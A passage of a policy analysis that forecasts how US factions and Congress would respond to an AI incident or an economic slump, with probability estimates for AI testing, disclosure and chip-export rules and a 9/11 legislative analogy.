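| Decentralists | For rules on big laboratories if a hosted model is to blame, on the defensive if an open one is | Firmer against costs that only large firms can bear |
| Progressives and unions | Towards a blocking power and a pause | Towards jobs and wages, away from testing |
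| Populist and religious conservatives | Towards compulsory testing | Towards rules on lay-offs and electricity bills |
| Tech right | Divided, with some accepting federal tests in return for preemption | Firmer against rules, which they would blame for lost investment |
| Security conservatives | Towards government testing, and faster if China is involved | Little change, though selling chips to China looks more tempting |
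| Safety advocates | Towards a blocking power or a ban | Poorer, but under less pressure of time |
| AI companies | Towards one national rule and protection from lawsuits | Against anything that delays revenue |

A major incident involving a hosted model would change the middle of the ranking most. The estimates would rise to 55% for disclosure, 50% for testing and 40% for a blocking power, putting disclosure and testing above location checks. The current 25% for disclosure already assumes a 10% chance of such an incident early enough in 2027 to matter. Without one, it would be about 22%. If the incident were an attack using an open model instead, the estimate for limits on open weights might rise from 3% to 25%. A ban on superintelligence would probably stay below 5%, because the president would have easier ways to look decisive.

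These increases are large but well short of certainty, because shocks don't reliably produce the laws people expect. Two days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Senator Judd Gregg, a New Hampshire Republican, called for government access to encrypted messages, but he dropped the idea the next month. Congress passed the Patriot Act within seven weeks of the attacks, and it included powers the Justice Department had wanted for years. Gregg's proposal, by contrast, had no agreed text and faced the industry that had just defeated key escrow.

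The same contrast appeared on a smaller scale in 2026. The Senate talks on AI safety began after the summer's cyber incidents and the resignation of an Anthropic researcher, according to LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. The senators were still working out what they wanted when attention moved on, whereas the chip bills were ready before the Nvidia scandal broke. Supporters of testing would therefore gain more from an incident if they had already settled who runs the tests and what happens to state laws.

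A slump would change the ranking less. The author would lower the estimates to 20% for disclosure and 15% for testing, since moderates would give more weight to the argument that rules eliminate jobs. Safety advocates would also have less money. Leicht expects employees of the leading laboratories to become rich when their companies go public and to spend some of that wealth on AI policy, but a weak stock market would delay this. The industry's super PACs would have less to spend as well, so the balance between the two sides might not change much.

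A slump in 2027 would come too late to keep the chip limits out of this month's defence bill, but it could affect whether Congress renews them. Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from China, although it still earned $2.4 billion there last quarter from less advanced chips. If sales elsewhere fell, the company and its shareholders would press much harder for access to China when the limits came up for renewal after 18 months.
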